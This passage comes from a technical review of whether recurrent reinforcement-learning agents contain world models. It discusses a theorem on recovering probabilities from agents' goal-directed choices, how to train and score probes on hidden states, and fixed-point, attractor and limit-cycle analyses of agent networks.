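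The estimate is less precise for a less reliable agent. With d = 0.5, the agent may pick the worse bet if that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could then switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

Each attempt uses up two sub-goals, one for getting to the cell and trying the move, and one for the result. The first step to the left or right is a further sub-goal, so a goal depth of n allows (n − 1)/2 attempts. If P̂ is the researcher's estimate, the theorem's error bound is:

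|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

When d = 0, the right-hand side is just the standard deviation of the proportion of successes in (n − 1)/2 attempts. For P = 0.5 the bound works out as follows:

| Goal depth n | Attempts | Failure rate d | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 51 | 25 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 51 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

At depth 5, even a perfect agent's choices reveal little about P. At depth 51, an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one still reveals P to within 0.14. For any failure rate below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer. In practice, though, the error can still be large relative to P when events are rare. If P = 0.01, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 51 is 0.02, twice P, so an agent can be very capable without having learned much about unlikely outcomes.

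By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent need not reveal anything about the probabilities if it only has goals it must achieve in its next step. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. In the extreme case where all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, whatever the probabilities are.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those that had learned from 10,000. This is encouraging because all the agents failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions. However, the researchers had built these agents to plan with an explicit world model, so the experiment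 shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, not that model-free training produces one.

### Random policies and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removes both assumptions.

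For agents that choose at random, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tosses a fair coin between the two bets always has at least half the best possible chance of success, but nothing about P can be inferred from its choices. If the failure rate is below one half, the agent has to favour the better bet whenever the difference is large, so the researcher can look for the point at which its more frequent first step changes. The bound is looser for these agents, at 0.18 instead of 0.10 for P = 0.5, 25 attempts and no failures.

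Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. In the icy-cell example, the either-or goal covers all 1,024 possible sequences of ten successes and failures. The new proof uses goals with only two alternatives, such as getting through r times in a row or failing s times in a row.

The extension to partial observation seems more relevant to the agents in this field, since the blind navigator and the simulated foragers never see their whole environment. But it holds even for an agent that sees nothing at all. The goals refer to the true states and have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the icy cell and try to move up as often as the goal requires, and it may succeed without noticing. Its only intelligent choice is at the first step, where it has to know which bet is better. Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd, and points out that the result fails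 if the goals refer to what the agent observes, and might fail if the agent were penalised for being slow. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem while having no idea where it is, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary notion of a map.

### Information in the policy

The theorem applies even to a lookup table. For the icy cell, the table would contain "right" for every k from 0 to 6 and "left" for every k from 7 to 10. A researcher could recover the probability 0.7 from these entries, although the table does not contain that number and makes no predictions. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

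The premise is also hard to satisfy. An agent that picks the better bet for every value of k can already discriminate finely between probabilities, so it is not very surprising that we can recover those probabilities from its choices. We do not know whether many trained agents can do this. The blind navigator takes a destination as input, but walking to one destination is a goal of depth 1. The bound is useless at that depth, so the theorem does not help us decide whether the agent's memory contains a map.

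Another limitation is that the procedure recovers the true probabilities, whereas a representation must be able to be wrong. Richens and colleagues show that the procedure can also recover an agent's own model, even a mistaken one, if the agent acts competently by the standards of that model. But this result assumes that the agent has a model, which is what is in dispute.

They raise a similar worry about experiments that alter a network's activations. They argue that expecting the agent's behaviour to change consistently assumes that it has a causal model of the world, so using these experiments to prove that it has one may be circular. This seems too pessimistic, because a researcher can alter an internal state without assuming that the behaviour will change. Sometimes it stays the same, as the choices of a language model did when Arghal and colleagues changed a single layer.

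Richens and colleagues also conclude that a sufficiently general agent must encode a world model in its activations, because its policy is a function of them. This is true only in a weak sense. The researcher recovers P by comparing the agent's responses to many goals, but the network pursues only one goal in any single run. Its activations in that run must contain enough information to choose between left and right, but they need not contain P. The rest of the information may be in the weights and become visible only when the goal changes. A probe of individual runs' activations could therefore fail to find the probabilities, even though the theorem guarantees that the policy contains them.

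## Decoding information from the hidden state

Researchers usually look for a map or a plan in a hidden state by training a probe. For example, to train a probe that predicts the agent's position, they freeze the agent's weights, run the agent, and record the hidden state h(t) and the true position y(t) at every step t. The simulator supplies the true position. They then train the probe to predict y(t) from h(t).

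### Training and scoring a probe

A linear probe predicts each coordinate as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant:

ŷ(t) = A h(t) + b

With 512 hidden units and two coordinates, A contains 1,024 weights and b two constants. Ridge regression chooses these numbers by minimising

Σ ‖y(t) − A h(t) − b‖² + α‖A‖²

The first term is the squared error over the training examples. The second penalises large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, a unit that is almost always silent could get a very large weight because of the few steps on which it happened to fire.

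Researchers prefer linear probes because a more powerful probe might compute the answer itself. The agent's next layer also computes weighted sums of h, so it could easily extract whatever a linear probe extracts. But even a linear probe can compute something the agent hasn't. If the hidden state only stored the last 50 moves in separate units, a linear probe could add them up to get the agent's displacement, even though nothing in the agent had done so.

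A probe with a thousand adjustable numbers can also fit chance patterns in its training data, so the researcher scores it on held-out steps. Hidden states one step apart are often nearly identical, so picking test steps at random leaves a near copy of each one in the training data. Holding out long stretches of time is safer, and holding out whole mazes is safer still.

A common metric for positions is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared distance between prediction and truth. Accuracy can be misleading for yes-or-no variables. If an agent is low on energy on 10% of steps, a probe for low energy that always answers "no" is 90% accurate. Many researchers therefore use the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gets an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect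 probe gets 1.

### What to compare the score with

Even an AUC of 0.95 means little by itself, because the variable might be equally easy to predict from the agent's input. If a sensor detects a wall ahead, almost any network that passes its input along will contain that information. Training the same kind of probe on the raw observation o(t) provides a baseline. Only the amount by which the probe on h(t) outperforms this baseline is evidence that the network has remembered something or made it easier to extract. Including the last few observations in the baseline makes the comparison stricter, since a hidden state may be little more than a record of recent input.

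Another danger is that the probe has memorised the answers. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to detect this in language models. They give each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and train a probe to predict the labels. The labels mean nothing, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Their measure is:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

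In a maze, a researcher could toss a coin for each cell and train a probe to predict the result from the hidden state. Suppose the probe identifies dead ends with 95% accuracy and the coin tosses with 93%. Its selectivity is only 2 points, so it may have memorised which cells are dead ends. Linear probes can do this too if the maze is small. With 100 cells and 512 units, a linear probe can fit any labelling if each cell produces its own pattern of activity and no pattern is a weighted combination of the others. It could not fit every labelling of the 9,216 cells in the foraging agents' arena.

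A claim about the future needs a further comparison, with a probe that receives the agent's present position, heading and last few moves. The quantity of interest is the information that the hidden state adds to these:

I( y(t+k) ; h(t) | y(t), recent moves )

If this is zero, the hidden state predicts where the agent will be in k steps only because it reflects where the agent is and how it has been moving.

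### Decoding the future without a plan

Suppose an agent always walks clockwise around a circular corridor of 12 cells, one cell per step. Five steps take it 150 degrees around the circle. If it is now e(t) east and n(t) north of the centre, then five steps later it will be at

e(t+5) = −0.87 e(t) + 0.50 n(t)
n(t+5) = −0.50 e(t) − 0.87 n(t)

These are weighted sums, so if a linear probe can recover the agent's present position from its hidden state, another can recover its position five or five thousand steps later. By this measure the agent has an unlimited planning horizon even though it need not represent anything beyond its current cell, because the horizon measures how regular the agent's movement is.

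To test for more than this, a researcher needs trials that have the same present but different futures. Suppose the corridor has a side exit at cell 9, and a coloured light at cell 2 shows whether the agent should take it on this lap. The researcher records the hidden state at cell 6, where the agent's position, recent moves and current observation are the same on every trial. A probe on present position can do no better than guess whether the agent will take the exit. If a probe on the hidden state does better, the hidden state contains information about the future beyond what the present position provides.

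However, that information might only be a memory of the light. To test this, the researcher could train the agent under two rules, one in which green means "exit" and one in which red does, with a sign at the start of each episode showing which rule applies. A probe trained under one rule and tested under the other should get nearly every trial wrong if it decodes the colour, but should still work if it decodes the upcoming route.

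Another useful trial is to block the corridor ahead. Once the agent has seen the block but before it turns round, a probe that reads an intended route should switch to predicting anticlockwise movement, while one that relies on present position and habit should still predict clockwise movement. Success in both trials would show only that the agent had settled on a course before taking it. It could do so by storing a command to turn at the next junction, without comparing routes.

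### Position and planning in ForageWorld

These comparisons matter for the foraging agents that Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained in their simulated landscape, ForageWorld. Training lasted three billion steps, with a newly generated arena for every episode. At each step, the agent's reward was

0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5))

The reward is 0.5 when all four levels are above 5 and −0.3 when all are below. It includes no bonus for exploring or for returning to a known place. Even so, the agents explored in loops and then began to revisit patches of food. Badman, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) report in *ForageWorld* that the agents travelled directly to patches that had been out of view for hundreds of steps. Agents without recurrence often got trapped in small loops and died much sooner. These results are good evidence that the recurrent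 agents rely on memory.

To find out what guided the agents' choice of patch, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. They used 7,978 cases from five agents to predict whether an agent would choose a given patch, based on the patch's history 50 steps before the agent ate. Agents preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows, their food. The coefficients for these two features had magnitudes of about 0.60 and 0.53, and no other feature's reached 0.1. Agents slightly avoided patches where they had met predators or had already eaten a lot. The effect of time spent in a patch is unclear because the figure caption describes a mild preference for longer stays, but the coefficient in the full results is negative.

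In their 2026 blog post on the study, Simmons-Edler and colleagues take these preferences to show that the agents track patch histories over hundreds or thousands of steps and use them to choose. The regression is weak support for this. Its log-likelihood of −5,019 means it typically gives the agent's actual choice a probability of 53%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. It also has no term for distance, although a recently visited patch is often nearby and an agent that will eat in 50 steps cannot be more than 50 cells from its meal. Even without tracking patch histories, an agent that wandered and ate any cow it met would eat more often where there were more cows.

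The evidence for looking ahead comes mainly from the ridge decoders. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained a separate one for each time offset, using the first 75% of each episode, and tested it on the remaining 25%. They plot the errors as curves and report a horizon of 50 to 100 steps, but don't say how large the errors are in cells. A decoder can beat chance at 100 steps and still be many cells off, so the horizon does not show how precisely the hidden state specifies a destination.

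The chance level is based on the agent's average displacement. On the most demanding interpretation, it equals the error of guessing that the agent will stay where it is. But a probe that knows only the present position can beat that guess. Let σ be the standard deviation of one coordinate, and ρ the correlation between that coordinate now and k steps later. If σ stays constant over time, the root-mean-square errors are:

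guessing no movement: σ √(2(1 − ρ))
best linear prediction from present position: σ √(1 − ρ²)

Predicting from present position gives a smaller error than guessing no movement whenever ρ is below 1. At ρ = 0.5, the errors are 0.87σ and 1.00σ. The prediction does better because an agent near the edge of an arena is more likely to move back towards the middle than further out. In ForageWorld, ρ probably falls slowly, since agents move at most one cell per step and sleep through about a quarter of their steps. A probe could therefore beat chance over long horizons with no information about a route.

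The decoders could predict the agent's future position relative to its starting point, but their predictions relative to the agent itself stayed at chance. This result, too, is easier to explain if the decoders relied on present position. If the hidden state contained a route, we might expect it to indicate which way the agent was about to go from where it stood. The result is not decisive, because converting a route into directions relative to the agent's body may require multiplying position by heading, which a linear probe cannot do.

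### What the auxiliary loss contributes

The auxiliary objective, or auxiliary loss, also provides a simple explanation for why the hidden state contains the present position, because it penalised errors in the position that a small output layer computed from h(t). *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain* (2023) describes such objectives as a way to preserve information that may be relevant for learning in internal representations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues chose a weight of 0.025 for theirs from several values to balance performance against the quality of the position encoding, so they tuned the agents partly for the property that their decoders then measured.

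The auxiliary loss could thus put the agent's present position into the hidden state, and smooth, habitual movement could make that position predictive of future ones. This would also explain why decoding fell to chance in agents trained without the loss. If those agents stored routes anyway, a linear probe might still have decoded future positions above chance, unless the routes were in a form it could not extract.

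Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that training agents without the loss had little effect on their movement patterns, although these agents did worse in large arenas. If so, the exploratory loops and later returns do not depend on the position code that the decoders found. However, Badman and colleagues report that agents trained to track their position explored more of the environment, in a way that varied with their uncertainty about where they were. The position code may therefore affect how widely agents explore without being necessary for their general pattern of movement.

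Pruning also shows that a higher decoding score need not mean that an agent makes better use of the information. Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the weakest connections during training, aiming for 90% sparsity. The pruned agents performed about as well as the unpruned ones, but their positions were moderately easier to decode.

In their blog post, Simmons-Edler and colleagues nonetheless call the decoding of future positions "a strong indicator of planning". They stress that they did not train the agents to plan or to predict the future. They also concede that an agent walking towards food could be planning its route, deciding from moment to moment or following a simple heuristic. These are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, so they rely heavily on the decoders.

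Their paper offers some further evidence. Decoding improved over training, and a single decoder worked across many arenas, so it did not depend on any one arena's landmarks. Most relevantly, the decoders for past and future positions relied on overlapping but different units, and the overlap shrank at longer offsets. If the hidden state contained only the present position, both decoders should use the same units. But a difference could arise if the agent also encodes its heading, because past positions tend to lie behind it and future positions ahead.

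"Planning-like" fairly describes how these agents behave, and there is good evidence that they remember places. The decoding results add little support for a stored route, because Simmons-Edler and colleagues do not report how well current position and recent movement predict the future positions they decoded from the hidden state. They logged the agents' positions at every step, so they could make this comparison without training new agents.

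### Agents with limited energy

Hayes (2026), in *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, compares probes on internal activity with probes on observations. Allostatic regulation prepares for a need before it arises, as when an animal eats before it runs short of energy. Hayes asks whether artificial agents develop internal states that work similarly. Some of the agents are ordinary recurrent networks. Others are spiking networks, whose units build up a charge and emit a pulse when it crosses a threshold.

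The agents forage for at most 40 steps per episode in a 7-by-7 grid with three resources and three threats. At each step they receive seven numbers: noisy directions to the nearest resource and the nearest threat, their energy level, the time elapsed, and whether they are standing on a resource. They also receive a "trace", a decaying record of recent observations that Hayes built in by hand. An episode counts as a success if the agent eats all three resources, hits threats fewer than three times and wastes few attempts at eating.

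His first experiment compares behaviour across ten versions of the task. The best agent succeeded in 98% of episodes with normal observations and in 31% with severely degraded ones. In the hardest version, with several handicaps and no contact sensor, no agent succeeded.

The second experiment uses internal activity early in an episode to predict whether the agent will eventually succeed. The AUC was 0.80 for the best spiking agent and 0.72 for the recurrent one, compared with about 0.50 when Hayes shuffled the labels. Shuffling removes any connection between activity and outcome, so the comparison shows that the result is not due to chance, but it doesn't show where the information comes from. Since success rates differ a lot between versions of the task, a probe trained on several of them could do well just by detecting how poor the observations are.

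The third experiment compares different sources of information, including for whether the agent is currently low on energy:

| Features given to the probe | AUC for later success | AUC for low energy now |
|---|---|---|
| Trace only | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Observation | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Observation without energy | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Internal dynamics | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Internal dynamics without explicit energy terms | 0.76 | 0.93 |
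| Core recurrent or spiking dynamics | 0.66 | 0.92 |

Internal dynamics predicted success no better than the observations did, and the hand-built trace predicted it best. Hayes correctly concludes that predictive information is distributed across many parts of the system, but most of it was already in the input. Similarly, the agents receive their energy level at every step, so it is unsurprising that it can still be decoded after Hayes removes the variables explicitly related to energy.

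In the fourth experiment, Hayes altered the trained agents while they ran. Removing the spiking units' ability to hold charge from one step to the next lowered the success rate by 45 percentage points on average. Switching off the contact sensor lowered it by 37 points, and deleting the trace lowered it by 31. But neutralising the energy reading lowered it by less than 1 point, and disabling the built-in mechanism that adjusts spiking activity to energy lowered it by 4. The agents' energy level was among the easiest things to decode, yet withholding it made almost no difference to their success. Energy may rarely matter in episodes of 40 steps, but these results are weak evidence that the agents regulate it.

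The alterations also affected behaviour and decoding differently. Both the success rate and the prediction of success got worse in only 13 of 55 combinations of agent and alteration. Hayes points out that a damaged agent may even become more predictable, because it keeps failing in the same way. He cautions that such alterations can put a network into states it never encountered in training. Altering a finished agent shows what it depends on, but doesn't show what it needed in order to learn.

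In the fifth experiment, Hayes tests whether internal dynamics predict specific events within the next five steps. The AUC was 0.65 for successfully consuming a resource, 0.60 for reaching one and 0.58 for hitting a threat, compared with 0.91 for current low energy. The agents' activity indicates the general course of an episode better than particular events, so Hayes credits them with "predictive control regimes", broad internal conditions such as approaching food or drifting towards failure. He does not claim that they have exact world models or distinct internal categories, since different situations did not form clearly separate clusters of activity.

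This restraint seems right, although poor prediction of events would not rule out a world model. The probes predict what will happen given whatever the agent goes on to do, not what would follow from each available action. Hayes leaves predictions conditional on particular actions to future work.

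## Fixed points, attractors and cycles in the hidden state

A probe treats every recorded hidden state as a separate example. It may show that an agent's memory still contains the colour of a light it passed 50 steps ago, but not how the network keeps that information. To find out, researchers study the rule that combines each hidden state with the current observation to produce the next hidden state, h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t)). They look for states that the rule leaves unchanged (fixed points), states that nearby states move towards (attractors), and loops that the hidden state follows repeatedly (cycles).

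### A one-bit memory

The simplest useful example is a network with one unit, no input and the rule

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t))

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A fixed point is a state that the rule maps to itself, and this rule has fixed points at 0 and about ±0.96. The slope of the rule at a fixed point determines whether small deviations grow or shrink. The fixed point at 0 is unstable because the slope there is 2, so a deviation of 0.01 grows to 0.02 and then to 0.04. The fixed points at ±0.96 are stable because the slope there is about 0.17, so small deviations shrink to about a sixth of their size at every step. A unit that starts at 0.1 passes through 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85 and settles at 0.96, while one that starts at −0.1 settles at −0.96.

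With an input u, the rule becomes tanh(2h + u). If the unit is at 0.96, a single pulse of u = −3 takes it to −0.80. After the pulse ends, it moves on to −0.96 and stays there. A pulse of −1 takes it only to 0.72, and it returns to 0.96. The unit therefore stores one bit, the sign of the last strong pulse. The stable points, or attractors, hold the bit, and the unstable point at 0 is the threshold a pulse must push the unit across to change the bit.

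### Finding fixed points in a large network

With hundreds of units, nobody can find the fixed points by hand. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a numerical search for them. For a network that updates in discrete steps, it minimises

q(h) = ½ ‖f(h, o) − h‖²

This is half the squared distance that the hidden state would move in one step, with the observation o held constant. It is zero exactly at the fixed points. The search adjusts h, not the weights. Running the network until it settles would find only stable fixed points and miss saddles, which draw the hidden state in from some directions and push it away along others.

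Different starting states can lead to different fixed points, so researchers repeat the search many times, usually from states the network visited during its task. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) started from 10,000 such states. Researchers also have to decide how small q must be for a state to count as a fixed point. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) required q to be below 10⁻¹⁰.

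The next step is to compute the Jacobian J, the matrix of slopes ∂f_i/∂h_j, at each fixed point. It replaces the single slope in the one-unit example. A small deviation δ becomes approximately Jδ one step later. The eigenvalues of J are the factors by which deviations in particular directions grow or shrink, so a fixed point is stable if all the eigenvalues have magnitude below 1. A pair of complex eigenvalues means the deviation also rotates.

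Sussillo and Barak tried the method on a network of 1,000 units trained to remember three bits, each set by pulses on its own input channel. They started the search from 600 states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction. To test whether the network used a saddle when switching between memories, they gradually raised the size of one pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse size increased, the hidden state came closer to the saddle and then crossed to the new memory. The other two fixed points had four unstable directions each and no obvious use, so a fixed point may exist without mattering to the task.

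The method can also explain some rhythms. Another of their networks received a constant input specifying one of 51 frequencies and had to output a sine wave at that frequency. They found a fixed point with two unstable directions in the middle of each oscillation, and the rotation rate predicted by its eigenvalues closely matched the required frequency. Since the input was constant, the network must have generated the rhythm itself.

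The eight stable states of the three-bit network are good candidates for representations. Each carries information about past pulses, persists after they have ended and determines the output. A state can also misrepresent those pulses, as would happen if noise pushed the network across a saddle. Fixed-point analysis explains how the memory lasts and when it should fail, which decoding cannot do here.

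### Line attractors

Two stable points can hold a choice but not a running total. The simplest unit that keeps one is

h(t+1) = h(t) + u(t)

If a hidden unit adds each input to its current value, starts at 0 and receives +1, +1 and −1, it ends at 1 and stays there. Without input, its update has a slope of 1 and leaves the value unchanged, so every value is a fixed point. The equivalent in a large network is a line of fixed points in the space of hidden states, called a line attractor. Along the line the eigenvalue is 1, so the state keeps its position, which can record the evidence received so far. In all other directions the eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude, so noise that pushes the state off the line dies away.

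*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) reports a line attractor in networks that classify texts, including Yelp reviews, by sentiment. The hidden state's position along the line could keep count of the favourable and unfavourable words as they arrive. Networks can also learn two line attractors. In a task common in neuroscience, the network receives two noisy streams of evidence and a cue indicating which one to add up. Several groups have found one line attractor for each cue.

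A slope of exactly 1 is hard to achieve. A unit with slope 0.99 has only one fixed point, at 0, but it retains 82% of its total after 20 steps and 37% after 100. That may be enough for a short task. Sussillo and Barak therefore also search for slow points, where q is small but not zero. They trained a 100-unit network to output the average of its last two input pulses, which requires it to store two numbers. The network learned a plane of slow points with only two true fixed points on it. A trial lasted about 30 seconds of simulated time, but they ran the network for 1,000 seconds to trace the drift along the plane.

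*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) similarly interprets the line of slow points in a decision-making network as the slowest path towards one stable fixed point. Within a normal trial, this is nearly equivalent to a line attractor, but after a long enough delay, states representing different totals of evidence would converge, whereas a true line attractor would keep them separate. Claims that a network stores evidence should therefore specify how long it does so.

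Researchers also can't tell what a line attractor stores just by finding it, since an agent could use one to count its steps or to track its distance from a wall. To find out, they have to know which inputs move the state along the line and how the rest of the network uses the state's position on it.

### Different dynamics for the same task

*Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2025) shows why it is risky to conclude that a network needs attractors for a memory task, even when many networks learn the same ones. Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 networks on each of three tasks: the three-bit memory, adding up one of two streams of evidence, and remembering an angle during a delay. The 40 networks covered four scales of initial weights, with ten random seeds at each. For each task, the networks learned essentially the same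 solution every time, with eight attractors for the bits, two lines for the evidence and a ring of fixed points for the angle.

They then trained more networks on the same tasks with an added penalty. The penalty was higher when a linear formula could better predict the first network's activity from the new network's, excluding the activity that directly produced the output. These networks still performed the tasks, but mostly by oscillating. One had no stable fixed point for any combination of the three bits. Another remembered the angle even though the direction that encoded it kept rotating in the space of hidden states.

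The new solutions' performance changed differently with the conditions, so they were not just the old solutions in another form. The standard networks usually did better under the training conditions. But one penalised network clearly outperformed them at remembering angles when the noise was high and the delay was long, and did worse than them when the delay was short.

These differences also affect decoding. In the evidence task, a linear probe very accurately decoded which stream a standard network was supposed to follow. For one of the oscillating networks, only a nonlinear probe reached similar accuracy, even though the network was using the cue. Likewise, a linear probe trained on the rotating memory early in the delay would probably fail later in the delay. If a fixed linear probe fails to decode something, that is therefore weak evidence that the network has not stored it.

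The training method affects a network's dynamics even without a special penalty. Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, trained 250-unit networks to base decisions on one of two streams of evidence. Some networks learned from rewards and others from the correct answers, and all stopped training at 95% accuracy. The researchers then extended the stimulus to see where the activity settled. Networks that had learned from correct answers nearly always settled at a fixed point. Those that had learned from rewards were much more likely to oscillate, especially when the evidence was weak, although they still held the final decision in stable fixed points.

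Kononov and colleagues think the oscillations help combine evidence, but they leave it to future work to disrupt the oscillations and see whether performance suffers. A trial of normal length may also end before the activity settles into the oscillation.

None of this undermines a well-tested explanation of one network. If an agent has eight attractors and uses them as memories, that remains true even if another network could manage without them. But it is doubtful that one network, or even 40 similarly trained ones, can show what the task requires. The doubt is greater for agents trained by reinforcement learning, because many of the standard examples of attractors come from networks that learned short laboratory tasks by supervised learning.

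### Explanation without representations

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists draw the more radical conclusion from dynamical analysis that once we can explain how a system changes over time, we may not need to mention representations at all. In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued for this using the example of the centrifugal governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine spins two weighted arms. When it runs faster, the arms rise and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down again.

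An engineer could instead have built a device that measures the speed, compares it with a target and calculates how far to move the valve. That device would use representations. In van Gelder's view the governor does not, because the angle of its arms and the speed of the engine continuously determine each other. A pair of coupled equations describes this better than a sequence of measurements and calculations. He proposed that cognition might be more like the governor than the calculating device.

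Randall Beer used dynamical analysis to study perception in a simulated agent. The agent slides left and right beneath falling objects and has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Its controller is a small recurrent network produced by artificial evolution. The agent moves back and forth under each object before catching or avoiding it, so its movements partly determine what its sensors detect. Beer attributed the agent's ability to tell circles from diamonds to the way the network, the body and the falling object affect each other over the whole trial, not to a unit that stands for "circle".

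*Dynamics Underneath Symbols* (Nakajima, 2014) studied a similar agent in a T-shaped maze. The agent senses only its own cell and the eight around it. On its way to the junction, it passes one of two markers, which indicate whether to go left or right. Nakajima compared the best agent after 100 generations of artificial evolution with the best after 1,500. The effect of a marker on the early agent depended on when the agent reached it. The "left" marker led it to the left from 10 of the 30 possible positions, to the right from 14 and to neither side from 6. The later agent went the correct way from every position.

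Nakajima holds that a marker's meaning lies in the ongoing interaction between agent and maze, not in a static internal state. This fits the early agent well, since no single state seems to mean "left". But he accepts that one might attribute a static representation to the later agent, because the marker had the same effect wherever it stood. Both agents are recurrent networks coupled to a maze, so a dynamical description applies to both and cannot show whether either has a representation.

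Defenders of representation have given a similar reply. William Bechtel argued that the angle of the governor's arms does represent the engine's speed, since it carries information about the speed and that information is used to control the valve. On this view the governor, like the thermostat, has a representation in a thin sense, and coupled equations describe well how that representation works. The two descriptions fit together in the three-bit network, where the eight attractors are both features of the dynamics and the network's memories.

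In a different reply, Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio accept that agents in constant contact with their surroundings may need few representations, but doubt that this extends to "representation-hungry" problems, where the agent has to respond to something absent or merely possible. Beer's agent always has the falling object in front of it, but an agent that returns to food it last saw hundreds of steps ago needs some trace of that food, in its memory or its surroundings. This distinction seems the better way to divide the cases, although the trace might still be much simpler than a map.

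Even if an agent has representations, its hidden state depends on observations that its own actions bring about. The dynamical approach is therefore right that analysing the network alone can miss where a pattern in that state comes from.

### Cycles in agents that repeat a task

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, analyse the network and its environment together. Their February 2026 study describes the whole system by a joint state

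x(t) = (s(t), h(t))

where s is the state of the environment and h is the hidden state. When the agent completes an episode, s jumps back to the start but h carries on unchanged.

Some of the agents navigate mazes of 10 by 10 cells, each blocked with a probability of 30%, and see only the 3 by 3 area around them. After reaching the goal, an agent starts again in the same maze with its memory intact. Training rewards a short route in the last episode, so an agent does better if it explores early and later uses what it remembers. Other agents play games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with automatically generated levels.

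The study covers a simple recurrent network, a GRU (a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps) and Mamba, a newer architecture that also carries a state through time. It also covers two very different training methods. PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, calculates how to change each weight. Evolution strategies try random variations of the weights and favour the ones that work best.

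After a few episodes in a new maze or level, the agents settled into a repeated route. Their hidden states also settled, tracing a closed loop once per episode. Each loop typically ended about 10⁻⁵ from where it began, so the loops closed in the full hidden space of hundreds of dimensions, not just in the two-dimensional plots. Li and colleagues interpret them as limit cycles, isolated repeating orbits that attract nearby states.

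The researchers tested whether the loops were stable by disturbing either the environment or the hidden state. In the mazes and most of the games, the hidden state soon returned to its loop. It often took much longer in Bossfight and Bigfish. These games have moving enemies or fish, so the agent has to keep reacting to new situations and its observations repeat less regularly.

They also measured stability with a finite-time Lyapunov indicator. This compares a normal run with a copy that starts from a very slightly different state. If δ(t) is the distance between the two joint states at step t, the indicator is

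λ = 1/(K − 1) × Σ log( δ(t+k+1) / δ(t+k) )

with the sum running from k = 0 to K − 1. A negative λ means that the runs converge, and a positive λ means that they diverge. With K = 1,000, as in the study, a distance that shrinks by 1% at every step gives a λ of about −0.01, and only 0.004% of the original difference is left at the end. The values for trained agents lay mostly below zero across the tasks, architectures and training methods tested. Those for networks with random weights were positive.

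A negative λ can occur without a cycle. The one-bit memory has a λ of about −1.8 near its stable points, and it does not move at all. The negative sign also suggests that these loops differ from self-driven oscillations. A push along the path of a self-driven cycle permanently changes its timing, so λ should be close to zero over a long run. A clearly negative λ suggests that something keeps correcting the timing, and the repeated observations are the obvious candidate.

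### Why a loop is to be expected

Li and colleagues give much the same explanation, based on contracting networks, whose update rule always brings hidden states closer together within some region. They prove that if such a network's observations repeat with period T, every hidden state that starts in that region converges to a single cycle of period T.

A unit with no training at all can illustrate the theorem:

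h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t) + o(t)

Suppose a lap takes four steps and the observation is 1 on the first step and 0 on the others. Wherever the unit starts, it settles into a closed loop of the values 1.07, 0.53, 0.27 and 0.13. A disturbance shrinks to a sixteenth of its size with each lap, and the Lyapunov indicator λ is negative, at about −0.69. The unit has all three properties even though it contains only a fading trace of its recent input.

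An agent that repeats a route receives repeating observations, so if its network is contracting, we should expect its hidden state to form a loop. This makes it much less surprising that loops have been found in so many architectures and games. The contrast with random networks adds less than it seems to, because whether a random network is contracting depends on the scale of its weights. For example, a single unit with the rule tanh(wh) contracts whenever w is between −1 and 1.

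Contraction removes the effects of noise, but it also removes the effects of past events, which is a problem for an agent that needs a memory. A network that contracted quickly under all observations would lose the information about which of two corridors led to the goal once its recent observations were the same. Li and colleagues suggest that limit cycles help explain why recurrent agents are robust and adapt well, but the stability measurements do not test this.

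The fading trace is only part of the explanation, because the unit in the example cannot find its way through a maze. The agent's own actions have to produce the observations that keep its loop going. To test for this, Li and colleagues recorded the observations from one lap of an agent's settled route and replayed them repeatedly to copies of its network that started from 100,000 random hidden states. Most of the resulting stable orbits were "ghost orbits", which closed on themselves but produced the wrong actions, so they could not have sustained the route in a real maze. Only a few tight clusters of orbits produced the right actions.

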